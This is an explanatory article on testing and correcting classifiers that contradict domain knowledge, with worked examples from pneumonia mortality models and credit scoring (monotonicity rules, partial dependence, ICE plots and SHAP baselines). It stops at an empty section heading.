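# Correcting machine learning models whose explanations contradict domain knowledge

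## What it means for a model to contradict domain knowledge

A classifier is a computer model that uses patterns in past cases to sort new cases into categories or estimate how likely each category is. A bank might use one to sort loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. A domain principle is a statement that specialists in a field accept about how the inputs should affect the result. For example, credit officers hold that one more missed payment never makes a borrower safer. A field's domain knowledge is the collection of these principles.

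A classifier contradicts domain knowledge when it behaves against one of these principles. For example, a bank's model might lower an applicant's estimated risk when a missed payment is added to the file and nothing else changes. Models with good overall accuracy can do this. Sometimes the model has learned a quirk of its data, and sometimes the specialists are wrong or are considering a different question from the one the data can answer.

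### Asthma and pneumonia

In an early and much-discussed case from the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, a group of doctors and computer scientists from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the group's data on 14,199 adults with pneumonia, all inpatients, from a database covering 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of the patients died. The group trained its models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested their accuracy on the other 4,352.

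One of the methods, a rule learner, produced rules that a doctor could read, such as one predicting low risk for any patient under 23 with blood oxygen above a given level. Another was a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions. The network that Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* had 63 inputs and about 600 weights. They conceded that it was difficult to see what such a network had learned, or to add medical expertise that the data lacked.

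*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes a rule learner that found that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors who reviewed the rule considered asthma a serious risk factor, but on reflection they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek care sooner. Hospitals treated them as high-risk, sometimes sending them straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that produced the low death rate.

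The asthma rule does not appear in the 1995 or 1997 paper, so the story of its discovery comes from later accounts by Caruana, who was a graduate student on the team. The pattern is easier to confirm, because a reanalysis of the same 14,199 patients two decades later found it again.

The neural network was more accurate than logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input one fixed weight, but the size of its lead differed between the project's two datasets. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compares the two models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the smaller dataset, the network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the larger one, with 14,199 inpatients, the network led by only about 0.02. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients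 with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) also ranks a neural network first on the smaller dataset.

The team still decided not to use the network on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The asthma error alone would not have forced that choice, since Caruana and colleagues mention several repairs, such as retraining without asthmatic patients or deleting the asthma input. But nobody could list the network's other errors. The team had only inferred that the network contained the asthma rule, because a less accurate method had found it in the same data. They worried, for example, that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might rate them low-risk and advise against admitting them. Logistic regression had the asthma error too, but in that model someone could find the weight and change its sign.

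The worry about undiscovered errors was reasonable. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the inpatient data. Such a model has a separate curve for each input and adds up their values, so a person can examine each curve alone. This one also had ten terms that each combined two inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the estimated risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. He and his colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it. In the 2015 paper, they called for further investigation before anyone removes or redraws those curves.

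### The same problem in a loan decision

Credit scoring has the same difficulty. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has released anonymised records of homeowners who applied for a line of credit against their house. Each record has 23 features, or inputs to the model, such as the share of a credit limit that the borrower has already used. The model learns patterns from training data, which are past records with known outcomes. In the FICO data, according to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the outcome is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months of the account opening.

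A model uses such data to estimate the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a stated period. If the estimate for an applicant is 14% and the lender's approval cutoff is 10%, the lender refuses the loan.

For a lender, an AUC of 0.75 means that in three out of four pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, the defaulter had the higher estimated probability of default. AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving every estimate would leave it unchanged, although the lender would then approve far more people. The Brier score also depends on the size of the estimates. It is the mean squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0, and lower is better. An applicant with an estimate of 14% adds 0.14², or about 0.02, to the total before averaging if they repay, and 0.86², or about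 0.74, if they default.

Model types differ in how easily a credit officer can check them. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. One tree might ask whether the applicant uses more than 60% of their credit limit, and then whether they have paid late. In a neural network for the same task, many weights share the effect of a late payment, and no single one of them shows its direction. An additive model keeps that effect in one place. Without the two-feature terms, its formula is

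g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the probability of default, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is the curve for one feature x. The function g converts a probability p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale on which the contributions add up. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a probability of 10%. If the late-payment curve adds 0.7 for this applicant and the curve for length of credit history subtracts 0.3, the total is −1.8, which corresponds to 14%.

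Boosted trees and neural networks have no such curves, so people compute explanations afterwards. A feature attribution gives each feature a signed share of one prediction. For this applicant, late payments might add six percentage points to the average prediction of 10%, and a long credit history might subtract two, giving 14%. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the lender would have approved this applicant if they had made one fewer late payment.

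Suppose that the late payments had received a negative share, or that the change that won approval was one more late payment. Either would be a conflict, a case where an explanation shows the model behaving against a domain principle, regardless of what turns out to be wrong. Some conflicts are less obvious. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes a hypothetical model that favours applicants with two to four years in their current job and penalises those with five or more. An applicant who is told that "length of employment" counted against her cannot tell whether more or less time in the job would help.

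A violation is a pair of inputs for which the model's outputs break a stated rule. For example, suppose the rule is that an extra late payment must not lower the predicted probability of default. The model violates this rule if two credit applications are identical except that one has an extra late payment, and that one gets the lower probability. Confirming the violation requires running the model on both applications but doesn't require an explanation method.

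### Why a test set does not expose the fault

The pneumonia project randomly split patients from the same hospitals into training and test sets. The asthmatic patients in the test set had therefore also received quick, intensive care, and most had survived, so rating them low-risk improved a model's test score.

The Brier score makes this easy to see. If a share p of some group dies, and the model gives everyone in the group the probability q, the group's expected score is

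p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part does not depend on the model, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die in hospital care and 15% would die at home. On hospital data, a model that estimates 5% scores 0.0475, while a model that estimates 15% scores a worse 0.0575, even though 15% is the number a doctor needs when deciding whether to send someone home. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would only make that ranking more certain.

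*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) traces the fault to the labels, the recorded outcomes treated as correct answers in training and testing. The project wanted to predict the risk of death if every patient received the same care, but the labels recorded deaths under the care each patient actually received. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, describe the fault as a mismatch of questions, because the model estimated survival with usual hospital care and its users wanted to know about survival without that care.

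In their 1997 paper, the original team, Cooper and colleagues, recognized this gap and stated the assumption that bridges it, that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low one at home. This assumption fails for patients with asthma. They also explained that better data were hard to get because a trial that sent patients home at random would be unethical. Instead, they planned to use records that included outpatients, and suggested a trial of doctors working with and without the model.

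Whether the asthma pattern counts as an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating how much money to set aside for patients' care would make better forecasts by including the pattern.

Test accuracy can be just as uninformative in credit. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) uses records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders and constrains a model not to penalise people for paying their bills sooner. In the two-feature experiments, the constraint hardly changed training or test accuracy. A lender who looked only at accuracy would have had almost no way to tell the two models apart, even though they treat customers who pay early differently.

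### Justifiability in credit scoring

Credit modellers called agreement with domain knowledge "justifiability" well before the current interest in explaining black-box models. Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, assessed classifiers by their justifiability as well as their accuracy and comprehensibility. They proposed a way to measure justifiability and tried it on credit scoring and on predicting customer churn (which customers will leave). Lima, Mues and Baesens (2009), in *Domain knowledge integration in data mining using decision tables*, had already checked churn models at telecom companies for counter-intuitive patterns. For logistic regression, they looked at the sign of each coefficient. For trees and rule sets, they extracted a table of conditions and outcomes, then reordered and condensed it to find places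 where the prediction moved in the opposite direction from what domain knowledge suggests.

Banks had long built this expectation into credit scores by hand. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* describes traditional scores as sums of subscales, which are easy to take apart and follow the expected directions. FICO's score, for example, gives payment history a weight of 35% and amounts owed 30%. But in the talk *Imposing Domain Knowledge on Algorithmic Learning*, FICO researcher Fahner (2013) told lenders that flexible learning methods addressed accuracy and insight but gave "scant attention" to imposing domain knowledge before deployment. Some of the resulting models might therefore be unusable for credit scoring.

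Lenders have to explain refusals, and *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) argues that a model that violates the expected directions of effects cannot supply reasonable explanations. Such a model can also create bad incentives. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) observes that if being further past due can improve a customer's score, a customer who is slightly late has a reason to wait longer before paying.

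*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that validation teams would still reject a scorecard in which heavier use of a credit limit lowered the estimated risk, however well it fitted the data. The paper describes industry practice without counting rejected models, but its description agrees with how modellers still build scorecards. In the worked examples of *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), the modeller groups each feature's values into bins and decides in advance which way risk should run across them, except for missing incomes and some zero values. So even a conventional scorecard allows exceptions to the expected direction.

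Those exemptions matter because a justifiability test only shows that a model and the experts disagree, not which of them is mistaken. In the asthma example, doctors were right that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was also right that pneumonia inpatients with asthma died less often.

### The order of the work

Correcting a model that contradicts domain knowledge starts with writing the domain principles as rules precise enough to test. It helps to do this before looking at the model, because people can find a plausible reason for many odd shapes in its curves. For example, when Caruana and colleagues saw pneumonia risk jump at age 67 in their model, they suggested retirement as a cause, but said such details might come from overfitting, which is when a model fits chance patterns in its training data.

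Once the modeller has the rules, they use feature attributions and counterfactual explanations to look for conflicts, and then have to decide whether the explanation, the data, the model or the principle is at fault in each. Lasko and colleagues criticise the 2015 pneumonia study for rushing this diagnosis. The study went straight from finding the asthma term to changing it by hand, when the underlying fault was that the model estimated the wrong quantity. Changing the weight for asthma does not help other patients whose risk at home differs from their risk in hospital.

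Revision follows diagnosis and can mean adding constraints during training, changing the data, or editing a finished model, as when *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) resets the predicted risk for asthmatic patients to average. The last step is to check the revised model against the written rules as well as the test set, because a sound correction may well lower the test score if the test data have the same fault as the training data.

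## Writing domain knowledge as rules a model can be tested against

The principle that missed payments count against a borrower is too loose to test a model against, even if credit officers agree on it. It does not specify which other facts about the borrower stay the same, whether a fifth missed payment matters as much as the first, or how a missed payment compares with a card used up to its limit. Modellers settle such questions by writing each principle as a condition on the model's outputs. In the formulas below, f is the model's estimate of risk, and r stands for all the features that a rule does not mention, which keep the same values on both sides.

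### Rules for a single feature

The most common rule is individual monotonicity. For a feature a that should never lower the risk, it requires

f(a, r) ≤ f(a′, r) whenever a ≤ a′

for every possible r. The number of missed payments is such a feature. For income, which should never raise the risk, the inequality points the other way.

Testing the rule means comparing two versions of the same application. Comparing different applicants does not work, because someone with two missed payments and a high income may well be a better risk than someone with one missed payment and no income. Alif and Afrin (2026), in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, measured how misleading such comparisons can be by drawing random pairs of people from American income data and counting how often the person with more of a constrained feature, such as education, got the lower prediction. The rate was 29% both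 for an ordinary neural network and for a network whose design made it impossible to break the rules. Some networks trained to reduce this rate lowered it to between 6% and 15% but broke the actual rules on nearly the whole range of possible inputs.

The modeller also has to choose which inputs to test. On the same income data, the ordinary network broke at least one rule for about 5% of people in the test set, but for 26% of inputs drawn from the full permitted range, which includes combinations that hardly anyone has. Alif and Afrin do not treat either figure as the correct one, because the choice depends on which inputs the model will receive in use.

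A diminishing effect concerns the shape of the curve as well as its direction. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, define it by two conditions:

∂f/∂a ≥ 0 and ∂²f/∂a² ≤ 0

Under the first, risk never falls as a rises. Under the second, each further step adds no more than the step before, so a borrower's first missed payment raises the risk most. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (2020) gives the example of a model that recommends coffee shops, in which each extra kilometre should lower a shop's rating less than the last.

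Whether a model satisfies this rule depends on the scale of f. Suppose that zero, one and two missed payments give log odds of −3, −2 and −1.1. The steps shrink from 1 to 0.9, so the effect diminishes. But the corresponding probabilities are 4.7%, 11.9% and 25.0%, whose steps grow from about 7 percentage points to about 13. The rule must therefore specify the scale. Individual monotonicity doesn't have this problem, because higher log odds always mean a higher probability.

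### Rules that compare two features

A pairwise rule requires one feature to matter at least as much as another. Chen and Zhang give two common grounds for such rules, time and severity. Recent conduct usually predicts more than old conduct, and a score that weighs old mistakes heavily gives people little chance to recover from them. A felony (a serious crime) should count for more than a misdemeanour (a lesser one), partly because a lighter penalty for the worse act could encourage people to commit it. Chen and Zhang treat the time rule as partly a policy choice, and would impose it even if the data showed that old conduct predicted more.

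Let s be the count of the more serious events and m the count of the less serious ones. Weak pairwise monotonicity, which Chen and Ye introduced in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022), requires

f(s, m + c, r) ≤ f(s + c, m, r) whenever s = m

for any increase c above zero. In their later paper, *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?*, s is the number of late payments in the past two years and m is the number before that. If a borrower has one of each, another recent late payment must raise the risk at least as much as another old one. The rule does not apply when the counts differ, because the effect of one more late payment depends on how many the borrower already has. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) makes a similar exception for a student with a strong maths score and a weak verbal one.

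Strong pairwise monotonicity is the same inequality without the condition s = m. In Chen and Ye's example, adding a felony to a person's record must give a predicted risk of reoffending at least as high as adding a misdemeanour would, whatever is already on the record. *Multidimensional Shape Constraints* (Gupta, Louidor and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed this rule as "monotonic dominance". If both features are yes-or-no, the weak and strong rules are identical, because the comparison can only start from a "no" on both.

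The weak rule can allow odd results, even for recent and older late payments. Suppose, with invented figures, that one, two and three recent late payments add 0.8, 1.1 and 1.2 to the log odds, and that the same numbers of older ones add 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. These curves satisfy the weak rule. A borrower with three recent late payments has a total of 1.2. When one of the three passes the two-year mark, the total becomes 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6, so the estimated risk rises only because a late payment got older. The strong rule prevents this, which is a reason to prefer it when one kind of event can turn into the other.

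Pairwise rules also depend on units. One late payment can be compared directly with another, but a rule that a late payment matters more than credit utilisation (the share of a credit limit that the borrower has used) is incomplete until it specifies how much utilisation. Gupta and colleagues handle this with a scaling factor C, which also takes domain knowledge to choose, and require one unit of the first feature to have at least C times the effect of one unit of the second.

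### A borrower who gains by paying later

Chen and Ye use a small example to show why the strong rule matters. In it, s counts debts more than 60 days late and m counts debts 30 to 59 days late. The table gives the probability of default for borrowers with at most two late debts. For simplicity, the additive model here sums probabilities directly.

| Debts over 60 days late | None 30–59 days late | One 30–59 days late | Two 30–59 days late |
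|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| One | 0.3 | true risk 0.35; additive model 0.5 | |
| Two | 0.4 | | |

The additive model gives 0.3 for one debt over 60 days late and 0.2 for one debt 30 to 59 days late, so a borrower with one of each gets 0.5. A borrower with two debts over 60 days late gets only 0.4. The first borrower can therefore improve their score by leaving the newer debt unpaid for another month. This does not violate the weak rule, because the comparison starts from a borrower with one debt over 60 days late and none 30 to 59 days late, and those counts are unequal.

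Suppose the training data contain no borrower with one debt of each kind. The additive model matches the true risk in all five remaining cells, so its error on the data is zero. A test set with the same gap would not expose the fault either. A more flexible model would not have to add 0.3 and 0.2, but it might do no better, because it would have no data for the empty cell. Collecting more data may not help, because borrowers who learn how the score works have a reason to avoid that combination. Someone has to write the rule down in advance and run the model on the missing case.

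With borrowers in that cell, the additive model would fit worse, but it still could not satisfy the strong rule without distorting its curves. In an additive model, the effect of one more serious event depends only on s, and the effect of one more lesser event depends only on m. The strong rule compares them at every pair of counts, so it requires

smallest slope of f_s ≥ largest slope of f_m

If the effect of serious events diminishes until the curve f_s is flat, its smallest slope is zero, so the curve for lesser events cannot rise anywhere. Individual monotonicity also prevents the lesser curve from falling, so it must be constant, and the model has to ignore lesser late payments. If f_s never becomes completely flat, the lesser curve can rise, but never more steeply than the flattest part of f_s. The values in the table break this limit, because the first lesser debt adds 0.2 while the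 second serious one adds only 0.1.

The same failure occurs in models fitted to real records. Chen and Ye trained an additive model on about 121,000 borrowers from Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset, and imposed individual and weak pairwise rules. If a borrower with one debt 60 to 89 days late and another at least 90 days late then falls 30 days behind on a third, the three debts contribute 1.4, 1.7 and 0.8 to the log odds, a total of 3.9. Once the third debt is 60 days late, the total drops to 3.4. In a model with the same kinds of constraint, trained on records of defendants in Florida, one felony and one misdemeanour contributed 0.50, but two felonies contributed only 0.37.

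Gupta and colleagues propose a weaker rule, "range dominance", which requires only that moving the more important feature from its minimum to its maximum changes the output at least as much as doing the same with the other feature. Additive models can satisfy this easily. But the additive model in the table already does, since its curve for serious debts spans 0.4 and its curve for lesser ones spans 0.3, so range dominance would not remove the reward for waiting. Instead of adding the late-payment counts separately, Chen and Ye put them in one joint term, which they fit with a neural network that enforces the strong rule.

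### Limits on interaction and influence

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A lender may want to limit this so that staff can explain each part of a score separately. If U and V are two groups of features that must not interact, the rule is

f(x) = g(x_U) + h(x_V)

for some functions g and h. To test it, the modeller makes the same change to a feature in U for two applicants who differ only in V. The change in f must be the same for both. As with diminishing effects, the answer depends on the scale, and a model that adds up log odds will generally fail the test on probabilities.

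Modellers often decide whether to allow an interaction by removing it and seeing whether accuracy falls. Chen and Ye also require the simpler model to satisfy the monotonicity rules. In the late-payment example, removing the interaction doesn't reduce accuracy on the available data but breaks the strong rule, so the two late-payment counts must share a term. The other features can still have separate curves. Domain knowledge can also require an interaction, as in the coffee-shop model, where the average review score should carry more weight when many people have left reviews.

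Some features should have no influence at all. For such a feature z, the rule is an equality:

f(z, r) = f(z′, r) for all z and z′

Deleting z from the inputs guarantees this. Chen and Ye removed race and sex from the reoffending data and age from the credit data. But the rule covers only direct use of z, and other features may carry much of the same information. Counterfactual fairness is a stricter requirement. As *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* describes it, changing a protected attribute must leave the model's output unchanged even when everything the attribute causes changes with it. Testing for it requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, whereas the simple rule needs only two runs of the classifier.

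### Choosing features and directions

Most lenders will start with individual monotonicity, and then have to decide which features get a rule. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, used four principles to make this choice for five public datasets. Each direction needs an economic reason and should agree with earlier credit research. Any evidence from data must come from the training set alone, since choosing rules with the help of the test set would bias the later evaluation. Finally, the modeller checks that the feature's numeric codes run in the order that the rule assumes. Where the evidence was mixed, Koklev left the feature free. The number of rules varied widely:

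| Dataset | Features | Features with a rule | Must not lower risk | Must not raise risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (online loans) | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| German Credit | 20 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 23 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 64 | 41 | 5 | 36 |

The Polish data have so many rules because most of the features are financial ratios with a conventional interpretation. For example, higher profits relative to assets should mean a lower risk of bankruptcy, and higher debts relative to assets should mean a higher risk.

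Koklev lists a reason for every rule, so readers can disagree with individual choices. Six of the nine Taiwanese rules concern late repayment and are hard to dispute. The other three are less secure:

- The rule for education requires risk to rise with the code, on the ground that less educated customers default more often. This works only because a higher code means less education.
- The rule for marital status rests on the observation that single customers and those coded "other" default more often than married ones. But a rule on the code also fixes an order between "single" and "other", for which Koklev gives no reason.
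- The rule for the size of the credit limit treats more credit as more risk, although banks tend to give larger limits to customers they already trust.

For categories without a natural order, *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* suggests using a separate yes-or-no feature for each category. The modeller can then set the direction in which some of these features may move the model's output and leave the others unconstrained.

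Training data can support the direction of an effect, but they are a poor guide where records are few. Chen and Zhang ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 people each, using a formula that obeyed every rule and included two counts with diminishing effects. They then checked whether the average outcomes at counts from zero to four also obeyed the rules. The averages broke individual monotonicity in 5.4% of runs for the more important count and 21.6% for the other, and they broke the pairwise rule in 69.2%. With their settings, only about 16 people in 10,000 would have a count of four on the first feature, and about 7 on the second. The true curves are also nearly flat at those counts, so a little noise can reverse the order of the averages. A pairwise rule that looks false in the raw averages may therefore be true, and the modeller needs to check how many cases are in each average before dropping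 the rule.

Recording whether each rule is a prediction or a policy also helps, because good evidence from data can overturn a prediction, such as the claim that larger loans are riskier, but cannot settle a policy question, such as whether a lender should forgive old mistakes. To check the directions further, Koklev trained models with every direction reversed, and they generally lost much more accuracy than models with the intended directions.

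Age is the standard example of a feature to leave free. Koklev notes that its relation to default is often U-shaped, with higher risk among the youngest and oldest borrowers, so a rule in either direction would be wrong for part of the range. Alif and Afrin left age free in their income data for a similar reason, but required the risk of heart disease to rise with age. Whether to set a direction therefore depends on both the feature and the outcome. Leaving age free still lets the model use it in any way that fits the data, so a lender that wants age to play no part needs a no-influence rule instead.

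### What "all else fixed" assumes

Every test so far changes one or two features and holds the rest fixed, but experts do not always have this comparison in mind. Someone who says that people with more credit cards default less often may be comparing group averages, which also reflect differences in income and age. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* shows that a rule can hold for one comparison and fail for the other. A model that never scores a poorer student below a richer one with the same record can still give richer students higher scores on average, if their records differ.

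Some features also cannot be changed while the rest stay fixed, because one is calculated from another. Credit utilisation, for example, is the balance divided by the limit. A borrower who owes $2,000 on a $5,000 limit has a utilisation of 40%. A test that raises the balance to $4,000 and keeps utilisation at 40% implies a limit of $10,000. It therefore compares the borrower with someone a lender has trusted with twice as much credit, and a lower estimate for that person may be reasonable. If the limit is also a feature and stays at $5,000, the three values are inconsistent and no real borrower could have them.

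A better test changes the linked features together. If b is the balance, u the utilisation, L the limit and d the extra borrowing, the rule becomes

f(b + d, u + d/L, r) ≥ f(b, u, r)

This is a version of what Gupta and colleagues call joint monotonicity. In their example, an extra bed alone may not raise a hotel's profit, but an extra bed with an extra guest does. Separate rules for balance and utilisation would guarantee that the joint rule holds, because both features rise when the borrower owes more. But they would also rule out the reasonable lower estimate for the borrower with the $10,000 limit.

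The FICO home-equity data include three similarly linked features about late payments: the number of accounts ever at least 60 days late, the percentage of accounts never late and the months since the most recent late payment. One newly late account can change all three, so a realistic test has to update them together. All three changes indicate higher risk, so a separate rule giving the correct direction for each feature would again be enough.

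Individual monotonicity is not enough when a debt passes from 30–59 days late to over 60. If the features record each debt only at its worst stage, the count of serious debts goes up by one and the count of lesser ones goes down by one. Individual monotonicity requires that the first change not lower the risk and that the second not raise it, but the net effect could still raise or lower the risk. The strong pairwise rule requires that the overall risk never fall when a lesser late debt becomes a serious one.

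## Finding conflicts with feature attributions and effect plots

Once the modeller has written the rules, they look for where the model breaks them. Besides feature attributions, they can use effect plots, which show how predictions change as one feature varies. Both methods reduce the model's behaviour to a few numbers, so they can miss violations.

An invented model with two yes-or-no features, L (a late payment) and U (high utilisation), shows how this happens. The four combinations are equally common, and the rule is that a late payment must never lower the risk of default.

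| | No late payment | Late payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| High utilisation | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.33 | +0.08 |

The model breaks the rule for everyone with high utilisation, which is half of all applicants.

### Effect plots

To compute partial dependence on L, the modeller sets L to 0 in every record, leaves the other features alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. Repeating this with L set to 1 gives the second point. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, gives the general formula, which in the notation used here is

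PD(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(a, rᵢ)

where N is the number of records and rᵢ stands for the other features of record i. A conflict would appear as a stretch where the curve moves in the wrong direction. In the example, the curve rises from 0.25 to 0.33, so it shows no conflict.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws one curve for each record from the same predictions, without averaging them. Here the curve for low utilisation rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and the curve for high utilisation falls from 0.40 to 0.36. The fall is itself a violation, because the applications at its two ends differ only in L.

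Partial dependence is the average of the ICE curves. If none of them falls, the average cannot fall either, so a falling average proves that the model breaks the rule somewhere. A rising average proves nothing. If a share p of applicants have high utilisation, the average changes by

0.20(1 − p) − 0.04p

which is negative only when p is above five-sixths. A lender with fewer such customers would see a rising curve, even if thousands of people were on the falling one.

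An ICE plot with ten thousand curves is unreadable, and a dip of four percentage points is hard to see when the curves start at very different heights. Subtracting each curve's starting value makes dips easier to see, and a program can count them. The curves still cover only the records and values that the modeller tried.

Partial dependence and ICE plots both give records values that they could hardly have. Accumulated local effects, which *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) lists among the alternatives to SHAP, reduce this problem by making only small changes. The modeller computes them as follows:

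1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
2. For each interval, select the records whose actual value lies in it.
3. Run the model on each of these records twice, with the feature at the upper and lower ends of the interval, and average the differences.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

A conflict is an interval in which the curve moves in the wrong direction. L has only one interval, which contains every record, so the result is the same rise of 0.08. Accumulated local effects avoid many unrealistic inputs, but they still average over people for whom the feature has different effects.

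All three methods hold the other features fixed. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) treats partial dependence and ICE as special cases of a wider family of plots, some of which let other features respond to the change. For example, a missed payment might also raise the borrower's balance. Including such knock-on changes can alter the shape of the curve, so the modeller needs to choose the plot that matches the wording of the rule.

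A monotone plot cannot show that the chosen direction was right. In a tutorial notebook dated 2017 to 2020, Hall trained boosted trees on the Taiwanese credit-card data and used partial dependence and ICE plots to verify that the model was monotone. Hall set each feature's direction by its correlation with default, so a larger credit limit could only lower the predicted risk. Koklev used the same data but required that a larger limit could only raise the predicted risk, and both models would produce monotone plots.

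### SHAP values

A SHAP value measures how much the prediction changes when the applicant's value for one feature becomes known. This change depends on which other features are already known, so SHAP averages it over all the orders in which the features could become known.

For the applicant with a late payment (L) and high utilisation (U), the prediction with neither feature known is the overall average, 0.29. It is 0.33 with only L known, 0.38 with only U known, and 0.36 with both known. Adding L first therefore raises the prediction by 0.04, while adding it after U lowers the prediction by 0.02. The SHAP value of the late payment is the average of these two changes, +0.01. The SHAP value of utilisation, calculated the same way, is +0.06, and the two values add up to the 0.07 difference between 0.29 and 0.36.

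For p features, the formula is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature j. The term v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from other records. A set of 23 features has about 8.4 million subsets, so software usually uses a faster method. Kernel SHAP samples the subsets and works with any model, while Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees.

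A conflict in SHAP values might appear as a negative share for a late payment, or as a scatter plot in which the shares fall as the number of late payments rises. Neither appears in the example. L receives +0.07 or +0.01 when there is a late payment and −0.07 or −0.01 when there is none, and a credit officer would expect all four signs.

An attribution can also suggest a conflict where there is none. Suppose a model starts at a risk of 10% and adds five percentage points for each late payment, and borrowers in the portfolio average two late payments. For a borrower with one late payment, the attribution is −5 points because one is fewer than average, even though the model obeys the rule. Neither a sensible average or sign nor an odd attribution is therefore enough to tell whether a model follows a rule.

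Both mismatches occur in real models. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees on 435 British trial patients to predict whether bladder cancer would return. They then worsened one feature at a time to the next value seen in the data and counted how often the predicted risk fell. For the number of tumours, the SHAP values generally rose with the feature (a rank correlation of 0.84), but the predicted risk still fell in 19.7% of tests. They also built a version of the model in which worsening a feature could not lower the predicted risk, yet they counted 10.8% of its SHAP values for age as violations of the expected direction.

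The worst faults concerned tumour stage and carcinoma in situ, a flat, high-grade form of the disease. Worsening the stage lowered the predicted risk in 74.3% of tests, and worsening carcinoma in situ lowered it in 90.2%. Neither feature reached the top ten in the SHAP importance plot, which ranks features by the average size of their SHAP values and ignores the sign. The signed values did reveal the problem, since those for stage had a rank correlation of −0.85 with stage itself. Someone who examined every feature's signed values would have noticed it, so Abbas and colleagues' description of SHAP as blind to the problem is too broad.

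SHAP values are least informative when features interact strongly, as L and U do. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides a SHAP explanation should also report how stable the values are and whether they relate to the prediction at all. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which even exact SHAP scores mislead people about which features matter.

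### The choice of baseline

The baseline is whatever the method compares the applicant with. The calculation above used all applicants. Comparing the same applicant with a single reference person gives a different share for the late payment each time:

| Reference person | Their risk | Share for the late payment |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment, low utilisation | 0.10 | +0.08 |
| Late payment, low utilisation | 0.30 | 0 |
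| No late payment, high utilisation | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| Late payment, high utilisation | 0.36 | 0 |

The SHAP value of +0.01 is the average of these four shares. Only the third comparison exposes the violation.

In credit, a natural baseline for a refused applicant is someone the lender approved. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes two ways to choose approved applicants. One samples them uniformly from a band of scores, and the other selects those who share a leaf (end point) with the refused applicant in the most trees.

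Approved applicants are a sensible baseline for explaining a refusal, but a poor one for finding violations. If the lender in the example refuses anyone with a risk above 35%, everyone it approves has low utilisation, and the late payment's share is +0.08 or zero. The person who would expose the fault has a risk of 40%, so the lender refuses them and they are left out of the baseline.

### Which attributions preserve monotonicity

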